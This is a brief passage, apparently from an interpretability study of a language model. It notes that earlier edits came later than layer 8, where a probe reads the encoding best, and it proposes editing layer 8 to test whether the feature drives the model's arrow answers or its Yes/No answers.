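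All these edits came too late in the network to test the encoding that the probe reads best, which is at layer 8 in this model. Editing layer 8 and comparing the effects on the two forms of question would be more informative. If switching the encoded direction reversed the model's choice of arrow but left its "Yes" or "No" unchanged, the model would be using the feature only for the arrow answers.
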